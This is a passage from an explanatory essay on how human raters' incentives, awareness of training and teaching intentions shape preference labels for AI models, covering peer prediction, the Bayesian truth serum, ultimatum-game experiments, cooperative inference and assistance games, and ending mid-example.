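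Under a plain matching bonus, the rater who noticed the omission should hide it, because "present" will match 60% of the time and "missing" only 40%. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed an alternative in 2005, called peer prediction. The developer converts each label into a forecast of another rater's label and pays for the accuracy of the forecast. In this example, "missing" becomes a forecast of 40% and "present" a forecast of 15%. One suitable payment is:

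payment = 1 − (outcome − forecast)²

The outcome is 1 if the other rater reports "missing" and 0 otherwise. The rater who noticed the omission now expects 0.76 for reporting it and 0.70 for hiding it. A rater who found nothing wrong expects 0.87 for reporting "present" and 0.81 for inventing an omission.

Miller and colleagues proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium under such a payment, meaning that a rater who expects the others to be honest earns the most on average by being honest too. The proof assumes that raters share the same background beliefs, that the developer knows those beliefs well enough to calculate the forecasts, that different observations lead to different forecasts, and that raters try to maximize their average payment. Even under these assumptions, honesty is not the only equilibrium. In another equilibrium, everyone always reports "present" and each rater earns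 0.98, more than the honest average of 0.85.

The psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec published a method in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum, that doesn't require the developer to know the raters' beliefs. Each rater gives a label and also predicts what share of raters will give each label. The score has two parts:

score = ln(actual share for the rater's label / average predicted share for that label) + weight × sum over labels of (actual share × ln(rater's predicted share / actual share))

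The average is a geometric mean, which comes from averaging the logarithms of the predictions. The first part, the information score, is positive when a label is more common than the raters collectively predicted. The second part rewards good predictions, and is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

If everyone in the example is honest, raters who found the warning missing predict 40% "missing", and the rest predict 15%. With many raters, the information scores are:

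| Answer | Label | Actual share | Average prediction | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious omission | Missing | 60% | 27% | 0.80 |
| Obvious omission | Present | 40% | 69% | −0.54 |
| Other answers | Missing | 10% | 17% | −0.50 |
| Other answers | Present | 90% | 82% | 0.09 |

A rater who noticed an omission, and so thinks it 60% likely to be obvious, expects 0.6 × 0.80 − 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.28 for reporting it and −0.29 for hiding it. A rater who found nothing wrong expects 0.03 for saying so and −0.37 for inventing an omission. Honesty has the higher expected value in both cases because people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do.

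Prelec proved that honest labels and predictions form an equilibrium if there are enough raters, they share the same background beliefs, and two raters make the same predictions exactly when they hold the same opinion. He also showed that no other equilibrium gives a higher expected information score. For example, if everyone reports "present" and predicts that everyone else will, each rater's information score is ln(1), or 0, whereas honest raters average about 0.08.

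These results are hard to apply to preference data. The truth serum needs many raters per item, and those raters have to believe that honest answers earn more, even if they can't follow the formula. Both methods also reward sincere labels whether or not they are correct, so a rater who overlooked an omission has no incentive to look harder unless the payment covers the effort.

A rubric can also stop raters' private preferences from affecting their forecasts of how others will vote. Suppose all raters, including those who privately prefer answer B, expect 95 in 100 to follow the rubric and choose answer A. Neither method can then reward a rater for revealing a preference for B, because raters who prefer B make the same forecast as everyone else.

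### Whether paying for accuracy improves labels

These proofs concern what pays best, but raters may not respond to pay as the theory assumes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a bonus for accuracy with 2,784 crowd workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and knew the right answers from expert labels. They offered a random half of the workers a £0.75 bonus, on top of a fixed £1.95, for finishing among the most accurate 10%.

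The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small or seemed out of reach. Averaged over all the workers offered it, the bonus was worth 7.5 pence each, or about 4% of the fixed fee. They also suggest that workers were already trying their best and that the task itself limited them. The pattern of errors fits the second explanation. Workers caught 82% of errors that looked like misspelled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the definitions. Workers had those definitions in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen but still couldn't apply them reliably.

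Extra work had a clearer effect than extra pay. The researchers required half of the workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. A developer who requires a written reason only for a failed criterion could therefore collect too many passes. Workers with a favorable attitude to AI also accepted more of the wrong suggestions.

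In the earlier studies that Beck and colleagues review, pay tied to performance sometimes increased engagement and sometimes had no effect, and higher fixed pay did not consistently improve labels. The 2025 experiment rewarded correct answers, not agreement between workers, so it doesn't show that a bonus for agreement would be harmless. Workers could easily earn such a bonus by accepting every AI suggestion.

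### People who know that their choices train an AI

The best evidence on how people are affected by knowing how their responses will be used comes from researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who studied bargaining rather than preference labels. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Many people reject low offers, even though accepting would leave them better off.

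In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people accept or reject offers of $1 to $6 out of $10 over 24 rounds. They told a randomly chosen 110 of them that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and reminded them of this in every round with a webcam icon and a line of text. The other 103 weren't told about any training. The training group rejected more of the unfair offers, which the researchers defined as $1 to $3, but no more of the fair ones. The paper's test statistics imply that the groups' rejection rates for unfair offers differed by about 0.36 standard deviations.

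Participants could have rejected low offers to earn more later, because an AI that learned to offer more would pay them better. A second experiment therefore added a group of 107 people who were told that only others would face the AI they were training. This group rejected more unfair offers than the 101 people in the control group, by about 0.7 standard deviations. The difference from the control group was about 0.6 standard deviations for the 127 people who expected to face the AI themselves, and the two training groups did not differ significantly. Both also rejected more $4 offers than the control group, which had not happened in the first experiment.

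Rejecting unfair offers cost participants little in these experiments. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly selected round, so someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up an average of 5 cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (*PNAS*, 2024), Treiman, Ho and Kool reported five studies with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's own account, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In all five, people changed their choices to train the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit.

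Two variations narrow down why the training group gave up money. The group still did so when the researchers removed the webcam icon to make people feel less observed, as Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports. Results were similar when the researchers told some participants that nobody in the study would meet the AI, according to WashU's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*. This makes it less likely that people were helping others in the hope that others would train a fair AI for them.

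Participants who had trained an AI still kept to their new pattern when they returned two or three days later and learned that their responses would no longer train one. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit, though people may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices.

These results don't prove that participants were planning what the AI would learn. The researchers did not ask about motives, and Kool told WashU that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three experiments meant to separate intuition from calculation. They reversed the AI's role, so that it would learn to respond to offers participants made in a later session. A participant who wanted the most money should have accepted low offers, both to collect the money and to teach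 the AI to do the same. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which the researchers take as a sign of intuition. The result is good evidence against selfish calculation, but someone who decided after careful thought that AI ought to insist on fairness would also have rejected those offers.

People also have to take in the information before it can affect them. In *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool let some participants choose whether to join the AI training and whether to read how the AI would use their data. Most joined, but most did not read. Those who joined without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read rejected unfair offers more often. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation had about the same effect as a brief one. Because reading was optional, the readers in the first experiment may already have cared more about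 fairness. Still, a sentence about "model training" in a rater's contract is probably not enough to make the rater think about training while labelling.

### From splitting money to comparing answers

The ultimatum game shows that people training an AI can make different choices than similar people otherwise would, even when they don't benefit personally. This is a problem for a developer who treats labels as a record of what people like. Treiman gave a comparable example about driving in the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* article that Government Technology republished. People who know they are training a self-driving car might drive with unusual care, which could leave the car badly prepared for a city where drivers often run short yellow lights.

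The effect may also persist in preference labeling. A rater who has spent weeks choosing answers to teach a model could keep doing so after moving to a project where raters only pick the answer they enjoy more. Nobody has shown this for preference labels, but the possibility is a reason to recruit new raters when the purpose changes.

The direction and size of the effect do not carry over to ratings of helpfulness. Most people share a rough idea of a fair split, but they have no such shared standard for "helpful". Some people may also want to teach a model something harmful. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Users deliberately taught it racist and sexist language, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

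Unlike professional raters, the participants also had no rubric and faced no check on their answers, so the experiments can't show what happens when a rater wants to teach one thing and the rubric rewards another. Many professional raters know from the start that they are working on an AI product, which leaves no natural control group. Accepting or rejecting money also has its own consequences, whereas a preference label is already a report to the developer. Knowing how a label will be used might therefore affect it less than it would a decision about money, or it might change how the rater interprets the question.

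Participants did not know how the AI would learn from them, so they had to guess what a rejection would teach it. Raters face the same problem. A rater might mark A as "much better" than B to push the model harder towards giving warnings, without knowing that the developer discards the strength ratings before training.

### Separating the motives behind a label

A rater might enjoy answer B more, expect most other raters to choose B, and think chatbots should warn people about ulcers, as answer A does. With no check and no mention of training, this rater chooses B, and the label is evidence of their own view. With a bonus for matching other raters, they still choose B, but the label is evidence of the consensus they expect. If they are thinking about what the chatbot will learn, they may choose A, and the label is evidence of the behavior they want from the model. With test questions, their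 choice depends on which answer they think the developer's staff would choose.

The two B labels look identical in the dataset, and no agreement statistic can separate them. A developer can estimate the effect of a bonus, like that of a rubric, by offering it to a random share of the raters and comparing their votes with everyone else's. The same comparison measures the effect of telling raters about training, if the developer confirms they have read the message.

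A developer can also ask raters separately which answer they would prefer to receive, which one most raters will choose, and which one the chatbot should give. The Bayesian truth serum already collects answers to the first two questions. Raters can learn from the third question what the labels are for, and since the habit in the bargaining experiments lasted for days, it is safer to ask a different group of raters that question.

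## What a learner can infer from examples chosen to teach

The people who rejected low offers in order to train an AI had to guess what it would learn from each rejection. A model trained on labels, or a new rater reading a rubric, has the reverse problem of inferring what someone else meant. Either can draw a stronger conclusion from an example chosen to teach than from one that came up at random.

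*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways of teaching "even numbers": 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202. Someone drawing at random, with replacement, from a finite list of even numbers would be equally likely to get either sequence. A helpful teacher would choose 2, 18, 202, because a beginner who saw only 2s would probably think the concept was the number 2. A learner who knows the teacher is being helpful can also infer from 2, 2, 2 that the concept probably is the number 2, since there were much better ways to illustrate even numbers.

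### Three ways an example can end up in a rubric

Suppose a new rater knows that a developer's rubric rewards either brevity or accuracy, and thinks that the two are equally likely. The rubric will illustrate the standard with one pair of answers, with the better answer marked. Two pairs are available:

- In pair X, the preferred answer is shorter, and the two answers are equally accurate.
- In pair Y, the preferred answer is both shorter and more accurate.

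Pair X fits only the brevity standard, while pair Y fits both standards. The rater finds Y in the rubric. What the rater should conclude from Y depends on how the developer picked it, and *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) distinguishes three possibilities.

The developer may have drawn a pair at random from all available pairs and then marked the better answer, which the paper calls weak sampling. In that case, both standards lead to the same mark on Y, so the rater's belief in brevity stays at 1/2.

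Under strong sampling, the developer draws at random from only the pairs that fit the standard. The draw always produces Y if the standard is accuracy, but only half the time if it is brevity, so the probability the rater assigns to brevity falls to 1/3.

The developer may also have picked the pair to teach the rater the standard. If so, the rater has even more reason to think that the standard is accuracy, because X would have illustrated brevity more clearly. How much more reason depends on what the developer and the rater expect of each other.

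### The equations of cooperative inference

Shafto and colleagues describe those expectations with two equations. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the results are rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

learner's belief in a standard after an example ∝ teacher's probability of choosing that example under the standard × learner's prior belief in the standard

teacher's next probability of choosing an example under a standard ∝ (learner's belief in the standard after that example)^α

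The number α sets how strongly the teacher favors the most helpful example. When α is 0, the teacher is equally likely to pick any example that fits, and as α grows, the teacher comes closer to always picking the most helpful one. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout.

Each equation depends on the other's solution. One way to solve them is to start with a literal teacher, who is equally likely to pick any pair that fits the standard, and work out what a learner would believe. One then works out what a teacher would choose for that learner, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

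In the example, the priors are equal and α is 1. The calculation goes as follows.

**Round 1.** Under the brevity standard, the literal teacher picks X or Y with probability 1/2 each. Under the accuracy standard, the teacher must pick Y. A learner who sees X is certain that the standard is brevity. For a learner who sees Y:

belief in brevity = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/3

**Round 2.** The teacher now allows for that learner. X would produce a belief in brevity of 1, and Y a belief of 1/3, so a teacher of brevity picks Y with this probability:

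probability of Y under brevity = (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 1/4

A teacher of accuracy still has to pick Y. The equal priors cancel, so the learner who sees Y now has:

belief in brevity = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1) = 1/5

In round 3, the teacher of brevity picks Y with probability (1/5) / (1 + 1/5) = 1/6, and the learner's belief in brevity after seeing Y becomes (1/6) / (1/6 + 1) = 1/7.

| Round | Chance that a teacher of brevity picks Y | Learner's belief in brevity after Y | Average chance of conveying the standard |
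|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 67% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 80% |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/7 | 86% |

The last column is the probability that the learner assigns to the correct standard, averaged over the teacher's choices and both standards. After k rounds, the belief in brevity is 1/(2k + 1), which approaches zero. In the limit, the developer uses X to teach brevity and Y to teach accuracy, and the rater always infers the correct standard, even though Y fits both standards and the two never agreed on a code.

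A more determined teacher speeds this up. With α at 2, the belief in brevity would already be 1/11 in round 2. The equations describe where the reasoning ends up. Shafto and colleagues do not claim that people go through these rounds in their heads, and people may reach the same result by a simpler route.

### When teaching works, and when it cannot

*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) turned this model into a general theory. One of its examples has the same structure as pairs X and Y but starts with the learner instead of the teacher, so the belief goes 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on, and converges to the same limit.

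They also proved that, with equal priors and as many examples as standards, teaching can become perfect if and only if there is exactly one way to give every standard its own fitting example. Here the only way is to match brevity with X and accuracy with Y. If the preferred answer were shorter and more accurate in both pairs, there would be two ways to match standards with examples, and the rater's belief would stay at 1/2 however long each side reasoned about the other.

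*Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) proves that the rounds always settle on an answer, even when the numbers of examples and standards differ. It also notes that the process is slower when it has to rule out a match that originally fitted, as it does here with brevity and Y. The belief in brevity takes 50 rounds to fall below 1%. A real rater probably won't reason through that many rounds, so a belief in brevity of around 1/5 or 1/7 seems a more sensible prediction than certainty.

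The result also depends on which other examples the teacher could have used. Suppose the developer also had pair Z, in which the preferred answer is more accurate but longer. Z fits only accuracy, so a developer who wanted to teach accuracy would also have a clearer example than Y. By the same equations, a rater who sees Y now stays at 1/2, so Y is no longer evidence for accuracy, even though the pair and its label haven't changed. To interpret a chosen example, a learner needs some idea of the other examples the teacher could have chosen.

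Equal priors also matter. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) proves that the same procedure gives a solution for any priors, but that solution may leave the learner unsure. If the rater in the example of pairs X and Y starts out 80% sure that the developer wants brevity, seeing Y lowers this to 67% in round 1 and 62% in round 2, before it levels off at 60%. A developer who knows that the rater expects brevity has less need to use the clearer example, so Y is weaker evidence that the developer doesn't want brevity.

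Rubrics usually contain several examples, and *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) extends the model to teaching with multiple examples. The learner updates after each example, and the teacher picks the next one based on the learner's updated beliefs.

### Whether people reason this way

Shafto and colleagues tested the equations by asking 28 students to pick three lines from a set of 27 that would teach somebody else how the lengths varied. Most of the lines were close to average length, so a random draw would most often give three medium lines. Nearly half of the students picked one short, one medium and one long line, as the equations predict.

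Another 84 people saw three of the lines and judged whether lines of other lengths belonged to the same category. Some saw a set that a student had picked, and others saw a random set. Within each group, the researchers told some people that a teacher had picked the lines and the rest that the lines were a random sample. People told that a teacher had picked the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths. The paper's test statistics imply a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which did not depend significantly on which kind of set people had seen. Since the sets came from the same two sources whatever people were told, their belief about how the lines were chosen must have changed what they inferred.

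In a different experiment, people guessed the position of a hidden rectangle from two points. When both points were inside it, learners who believed a teacher had picked them tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners, while people who had picked the points themselves did not. When one point was inside and the other outside, only learners who had already played the teacher placed the inside point in a corner. Practice at choosing examples may make people better at interpreting them. If so, raters who have helped write a rubric could read its examples differently from raters who have only received it.

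### What children stop looking for

A learner who expects a helpful teacher to show everything important can also draw conclusions from what the teacher leaves out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) tested this in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* on 85 preschool children with a toy that did four things. Pulling a tube made it squeak, and the child could also find a light, a musical pad and a mirror.

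In the teaching condition, the experimenter said "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and made it squeak. In the interrupted condition, she did the same but then immediately said she had to go and take care of something. In the naive condition, she claimed to have just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. In the baseline condition, she showed no function. She then left each child to play.

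| Condition | Average time playing | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Naive | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| Baseline | 206 seconds | 6.2 | 1.15 |

Children in the teaching condition explored less and found fewer of the other functions. The interrupted condition is the most informative comparison, because those children were taught the same lesson with the same enthusiasm but had a reason to think it was incomplete. They kept looking for other functions.

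A second experiment with 64 children varied who received the lesson. Children who watched the experimenter teach another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, close to the 0.50 among children she taught directly. Those who watched her teach an adult found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that a lesson for another child also suits the child who overhears it, while an adult may need to learn something different. The children who watched an adult's lesson learned about the squeaker just as well, so they probably were not ignoring it, though the team could not entirely rule out that they paid less attention because the pupil was their own parent.

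The children's inference is rational if the teacher knows everything about the toy and has time to show it. In this study it was wrong because the experimenter deliberately withheld information.

### Reading a rubric's examples

A rater who opens a rubric is in a similar position to those children. Suppose the warnings criterion for painkiller answers comes with three examples, each about stomach ulcers or kidney disease, and the rater must judge an answer that doesn't mention pregnancy. A rater who treats the examples as a random sample of missing warnings would conclude little from the fact that none of them involves pregnancy, but one who believes the developer chose them to cover everything important may conclude that pregnancy doesn't count, and pass the answer.

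If the developer chose the examples that way, the rater has learned more from the rubric than it states. But the developer may have copied three convenient cases from last week's work without considering what they left out, in which case every rater who makes this inference will make the same mistake.

Convenient examples often share accidental features. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined the instructions researchers gave crowd workers for 14 datasets. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared a single dominant pattern, a phrase of two to four words. In 10 of the datasets, the pattern covered more than half of the examples. The paper argues that workers can easily notice such patterns and end up following them. Workers could do this without thinking about the developer's intentions, since copying an example is also the quickest way to finish a task. In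 either case, their responses reproduce a feature of the examples that the developer didn't mean to request.

A developer could use the equations to write better examples. In the brevity example, the developer could use X instead of Y to show brevity, and Z to show accuracy, because X and Z each fit only one standard. For the warnings criterion, the developer could show two answers with the same length, tone and accuracy, only one of which mentions kidney disease. Adding one case that barely meets the criterion and one that barely fails it would show where the criterion stops, much as people in the rectangle game marked points just outside the rectangle to show its limits.

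The toy experiments also suggest stating that a list of examples is incomplete. An interruption was enough to keep children exploring. Raters paid per item have less reason to explore than children with a new toy, and none of these studies tested whether a sentence such as "other missing warnings also count" would have the same effect on paid raters.

### When raters choose the examples

The same reasoning applies when raters choose examples and a model learns from them. Suppose a developer asks a rater to pick the one pair of answers that best shows what they value, and the rater picks Y over X. A model that treats the pair as random learns nothing about whether the rater values brevity or accuracy. If the model instead assumes the rater chose the pair to teach, it shifts towards believing the rater values accuracy, as the new rater did when reading the rubric.

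Bayes' rule shows where that extra information enters:

belief in a set of values ∝ prior belief × probability of choosing this pair, given those values × probability of this label, given the pair and those values

The Bradley-Terry model supplies only the last factor. The middle factor can safely be left out if the rater had no say in which pair to label, because it is then the same for every set of values and cancels.

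Most raters of language models are in this position, since they label whatever pairs the developer's software sends them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the selection of pairs as a design problem for the developer, who decides which comparisons to collect and from which annotators. Even software that looks for informative pairs selects them using earlier labels, so a learner can infer nothing new about a rater from the pairs the rater receives.

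Raters can still use the label itself to teach, but it gives them very few options. The teacher of brevity could choose between two true examples, but a rater with two buttons usually can't change an honest label without making it false.

The cooperative model becomes more useful as raters get more options. A tie button helps even when raters aren't trying to teach. A rater who cares only about accuracy and has to choose in pair X will pick the shorter answer half the time by chance, so a vote for it raises the probability that the rater values brevity from 1/2 to only 2/3. If ties are allowed, that rater would record a tie, so a vote for the shorter answer raises the probability to 1. A graded scale lets raters mark "much better" on the pairs that best illustrate what they care about. Raters who may skip pairs can label X and skip Y, as the teacher did. But people also skip pairs because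 they are tedious or hard to judge, so treating every skip as a hint would lead to many false inferences.

The idea that examples are chosen to teach fits best where raters write their own prompts, demonstrations or illustrative cases. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people teaching regular expressions, which are patterns that some strings match and others don't, by writing strings of both kinds. Their examples came in clusters, and the order mattered. For instance, someone might write a matching string and then change one character to show what breaks the pattern. A learner that treats the strings as independent draws would miss the connection between them. As a proof of concept, the paper shows how adding reasoning about the teacher to an existing learning algorithm can improve its results.

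People who correct a system also choose what to show it. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) reviews systems that outline objects in images and let a person mark mistakes. The person decides where to put each mark, so its position may show which error they consider most important. The review warns that a learner can lose the benefit of modelling people's choices if its model of them is wrong.

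### A game in which both sides want the same result

In cooperative inference, the teacher's only aim is for the learner to understand. Real teachers also care about what happens afterwards. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a model in which teaching arises because both sides benefit from the outcome.

The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a person's goal from their behavior, assuming that they pursue it efficiently. That assumption excludes teaching, because a person making coffee efficiently would not stop to show where the spare beans are.

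Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a set of numbers, θ (theta). The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ. Each observes the other's actions. The robot has to find out whether the human wants coffee, for example, and if so, its goal is for the human to have coffee, not to have coffee itself.

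In the paper's example, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples, and that the robot assumes the human is maximizing only the reward from the first two items.

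| The human makes | Reward from those | Robot's estimate of θ | The robot makes | Reward from those | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.0 |

A human working alone would do best to make two staples. But the robot would then consider any θ below 0.5 possible, take the average, and greatly overestimate the preference for staples. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, and the robot infers from this that θ is in that range.

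Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well instead of ones that earn the most reward. Raters who understand the training process might likewise choose labels for what they teach the model.

The paper's experiments support its mathematics but not yet its prediction about users, because a program played the human. The program moved around a grid on which some areas were more valuable than others, and the robot had to infer the values. When the program acted as an expert, it went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. When it chose its path to teach, it also visited other valuable areas. Over 500 randomly generated sets of values, the teaching paths led to better results on all three of the paper's measures, even though the robot still interpreted them as an expert's.

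Raters seldom share in the outcome as CIRL assumes. They earn the same fee whether the model turns out well or badly, and many will never use it. People in the bargaining experiments gave up money to train an AI they would never encounter, so some raters may act as if they shared in the outcome, but developers can't rely on this. The best joint strategy also requires both sides to coordinate beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

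### Recent work and its distance from preference labels

Researchers now often call these models assistance games, and two papers from 2026 extend the theory. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which the robot can learn the goal from a single action, provided that the person acts to teach and the robot expects this. A robot that assumes the person is only doing the task can't learn the goal this way, because several actions may serve the task equally well and leave the goal unclear. A person who is teaching can choose among those actions to signal the goal. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method on a simple block-building task.

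*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) drops the assumption that the two sides already know how to interpret each other. They meet repeatedly, the goal can change, and each must learn what the other's actions mean. The paper gives an efficient algorithm whose performance approaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best achievable, and proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory is true. Neither paper uses preference data.

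*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) studies a setting closer to what raters do. People compare two options and also describe which features matter to their choice, and the learner treats them as teachers who mention what is relevant. If a rater prefers painkiller answer A and mentions only its warning, the learner infers that tone played no part. It can then create extra training comparisons by swapping the tone of the two answers and keeping the label. According to the paper, this may be difficult with text, where a feature such as toxicity is hard to change without altering anything else. The inference can also be wrong, because a rater may care about tone but leave it out when the warning mattered more. The extra comparisons would then teach the model to ignore something the rater values.

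A developer can reduce this guesswork by showing raters what the model has inferred. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people make either-or choices, and the system describes in plain language the preferences it infers from them. People can confirm or remove each one, or in another version move it to a different category. The system then fits a Bradley-Terry model that balances the choices against these corrections. For example, a rater who chose answer A could keep "wants warnings about medical risks" and delete "prefers a curt tone", a distinction the choice alone would not reveal.

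## When the learner misreads how raters choose

A person can teach a robot by example only if the robot interprets the example correctly. Suppose a robot knows that it may use the pavement, but not whether it may cross the grass. It watches someone walk to the door along the pavement. If grass is allowed, a person who just wants to reach the door is equally likely to take either route, so the robot should lower its belief that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A person who wanted to teach the robot would have crossed the grass if it were allowed, so a robot that assumes the person is teaching concludes that grass is forbidden. That conclusion is too strong if the person was only walking to the door.

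In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) used this example to ask whether it is worse to mistake a literal person for a teacher or a teacher for a literal person. A literal learner assumes that people pursue their goals without regard to what it will infer. A teaching-aware learner assumes that people choose their actions to inform a literal learner. Developers who fit a Bradley-Terry model to preference labels use a literal learner, because the model treats each label as a noisy report of which answer the rater values more.

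### A proof in three lines

Let U(person, learner) be how well a person and a learner do together, for example how often the learner guesses the person's goal. A best response to a person is a learner that does at least as well with that person as any other learner would. The literal learner is the best response to a literal person, and the teaching-aware learner is the best response to a teacher. The teacher only has to be an improving response, meaning that the literal learner does at least as well with the teacher as with the literal person. Then:

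- U(teacher, teaching-aware learner) ≥ U(teacher, literal learner), because the teaching-aware learner is the best response to a teacher.
- U(teacher, literal learner) ≥ U(literal person, literal learner), because the teacher is an improving response.
- U(literal person, literal learner) ≥ U(literal person, teaching-aware learner), because the literal learner is the best response to a literal person.

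A learner that treats a literal person as a teacher therefore never does better than one that takes a teacher literally. This holds for any task in which the person and the learner have the same goal, even if the teacher teaches imperfectly.

The earlier example shows how large the differences can be. The preferred answer is only shorter in pair X, but shorter and more accurate in pair Y. A rater who values brevity picks X half the time if literal and three-quarters of the time if teaching. A learner who sees Y gives brevity a probability of 1/3 if literal and 1/5 if teaching-aware. Each score in the table is 1 − (truth − belief)², averaged over both kinds of rater, where belief is the learner's probability for brevity and truth is 1 for brevity and 0 for accuracy.

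| | Literal learner | Teaching-aware learner |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching rater | 0.889 | 0.900 |
| Literal rater | 0.833 | 0.820 |

The 0.820, for example, is the average of 0.68 and 0.96. A literal rater who values brevity picks X half the time, which scores 1, and Y the other half, which scores 1 − (4/5)² = 0.36, for an average of 0.68. A rater who values accuracy has to pick Y, which scores 1 − (1/5)² = 0.96.

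The theorem compares 0.889 with 0.820, but those two cells differ in both raters and learner, and a developer can choose only the learner. Switching to the teaching-aware learner gains 0.011 if raters teach and loses 0.013 if they don't, so it helps only if more than about 55% of raters teach. That threshold is specific to this example, and the theorem doesn't give a general one. It does guarantee that the literal learner has the better worst case (here 0.833 against 0.820), which is a good reason to prefer it when the developer has no idea how raters choose.

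### People who were asked to teach

Milli and Dragan then tested the four combinations on data from an earlier experiment by Ho, Littman and colleagues. Sixty people recruited through Mechanical Turk moved around small grids. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. The other tiles came in three colors, and each color was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. The learner had to work out the correct one from a person's route.

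Participants earned two cents per point. In the literal condition, only their own points counted. In the teaching condition, the researchers told participants that another person would see their route and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would also count toward the participant's bonus. These participants more often visited several safe colors and looped over safe tiles, which wasted time but showed what was safe.

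As the theorem predicts, the teaching-aware learner did significantly worse with literal people than the literal learner did with teachers. Surprisingly, the literal learner also did slightly better than the teaching-aware learner when people were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, so the result shows only that the teaching-aware learner had no detectable advantage in the situation it was designed for.

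According to the theorem, the literal learner can't do better than the teaching-aware learner when teachers follow the model, so the real teachers must have departed from it. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with programs that followed the model exactly, the teaching-aware learner did better, as expected.

Not everyone who was asked to teach did so. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70.0% of people in the teaching condition, whereas the literal model fit better for 89.7% of people in the literal condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest acted literally, the teaching-aware learner's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's accuracy hardly changed.

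People may also switch between teaching and acting literally from one step to the next. When a simulation had everyone follow the teaching model on half of their steps, the teaching-aware learner's accuracy fell only slightly, to 97%. When the simulation instead used a separate mixture estimated for each person, accuracy again fell to 90%. The variation between people therefore reduced accuracy more than the average amount of teaching did.

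This explains only part of the result, because even at 90% the teaching-aware learner would have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people departed from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal learner was more robust to these too.

These participants earned a bonus for what their pupil learned and believed the pupil was a person, so the share of paid raters who don't teach is probably higher than three in ten.

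### A model that predicts better and infers worse

Milli and Dragan found that giving the learner a more accurate model of people did not improve its guesses. The model they used, the step-by-step mixture, predicted the teachers' routes far better than either pure model.

They also constructed a small example in which a better model of people makes the guesses worse. It is abstract, but it fits the pairs of answers used earlier if we add pair Z, in which the preferred answer is more accurate but longer. Nine raters each pick one pair to show what they value:

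| | Picked X | Picked Y | Picked Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters who value brevity | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Six raters who value accuracy | 0 | 2 | 4 |

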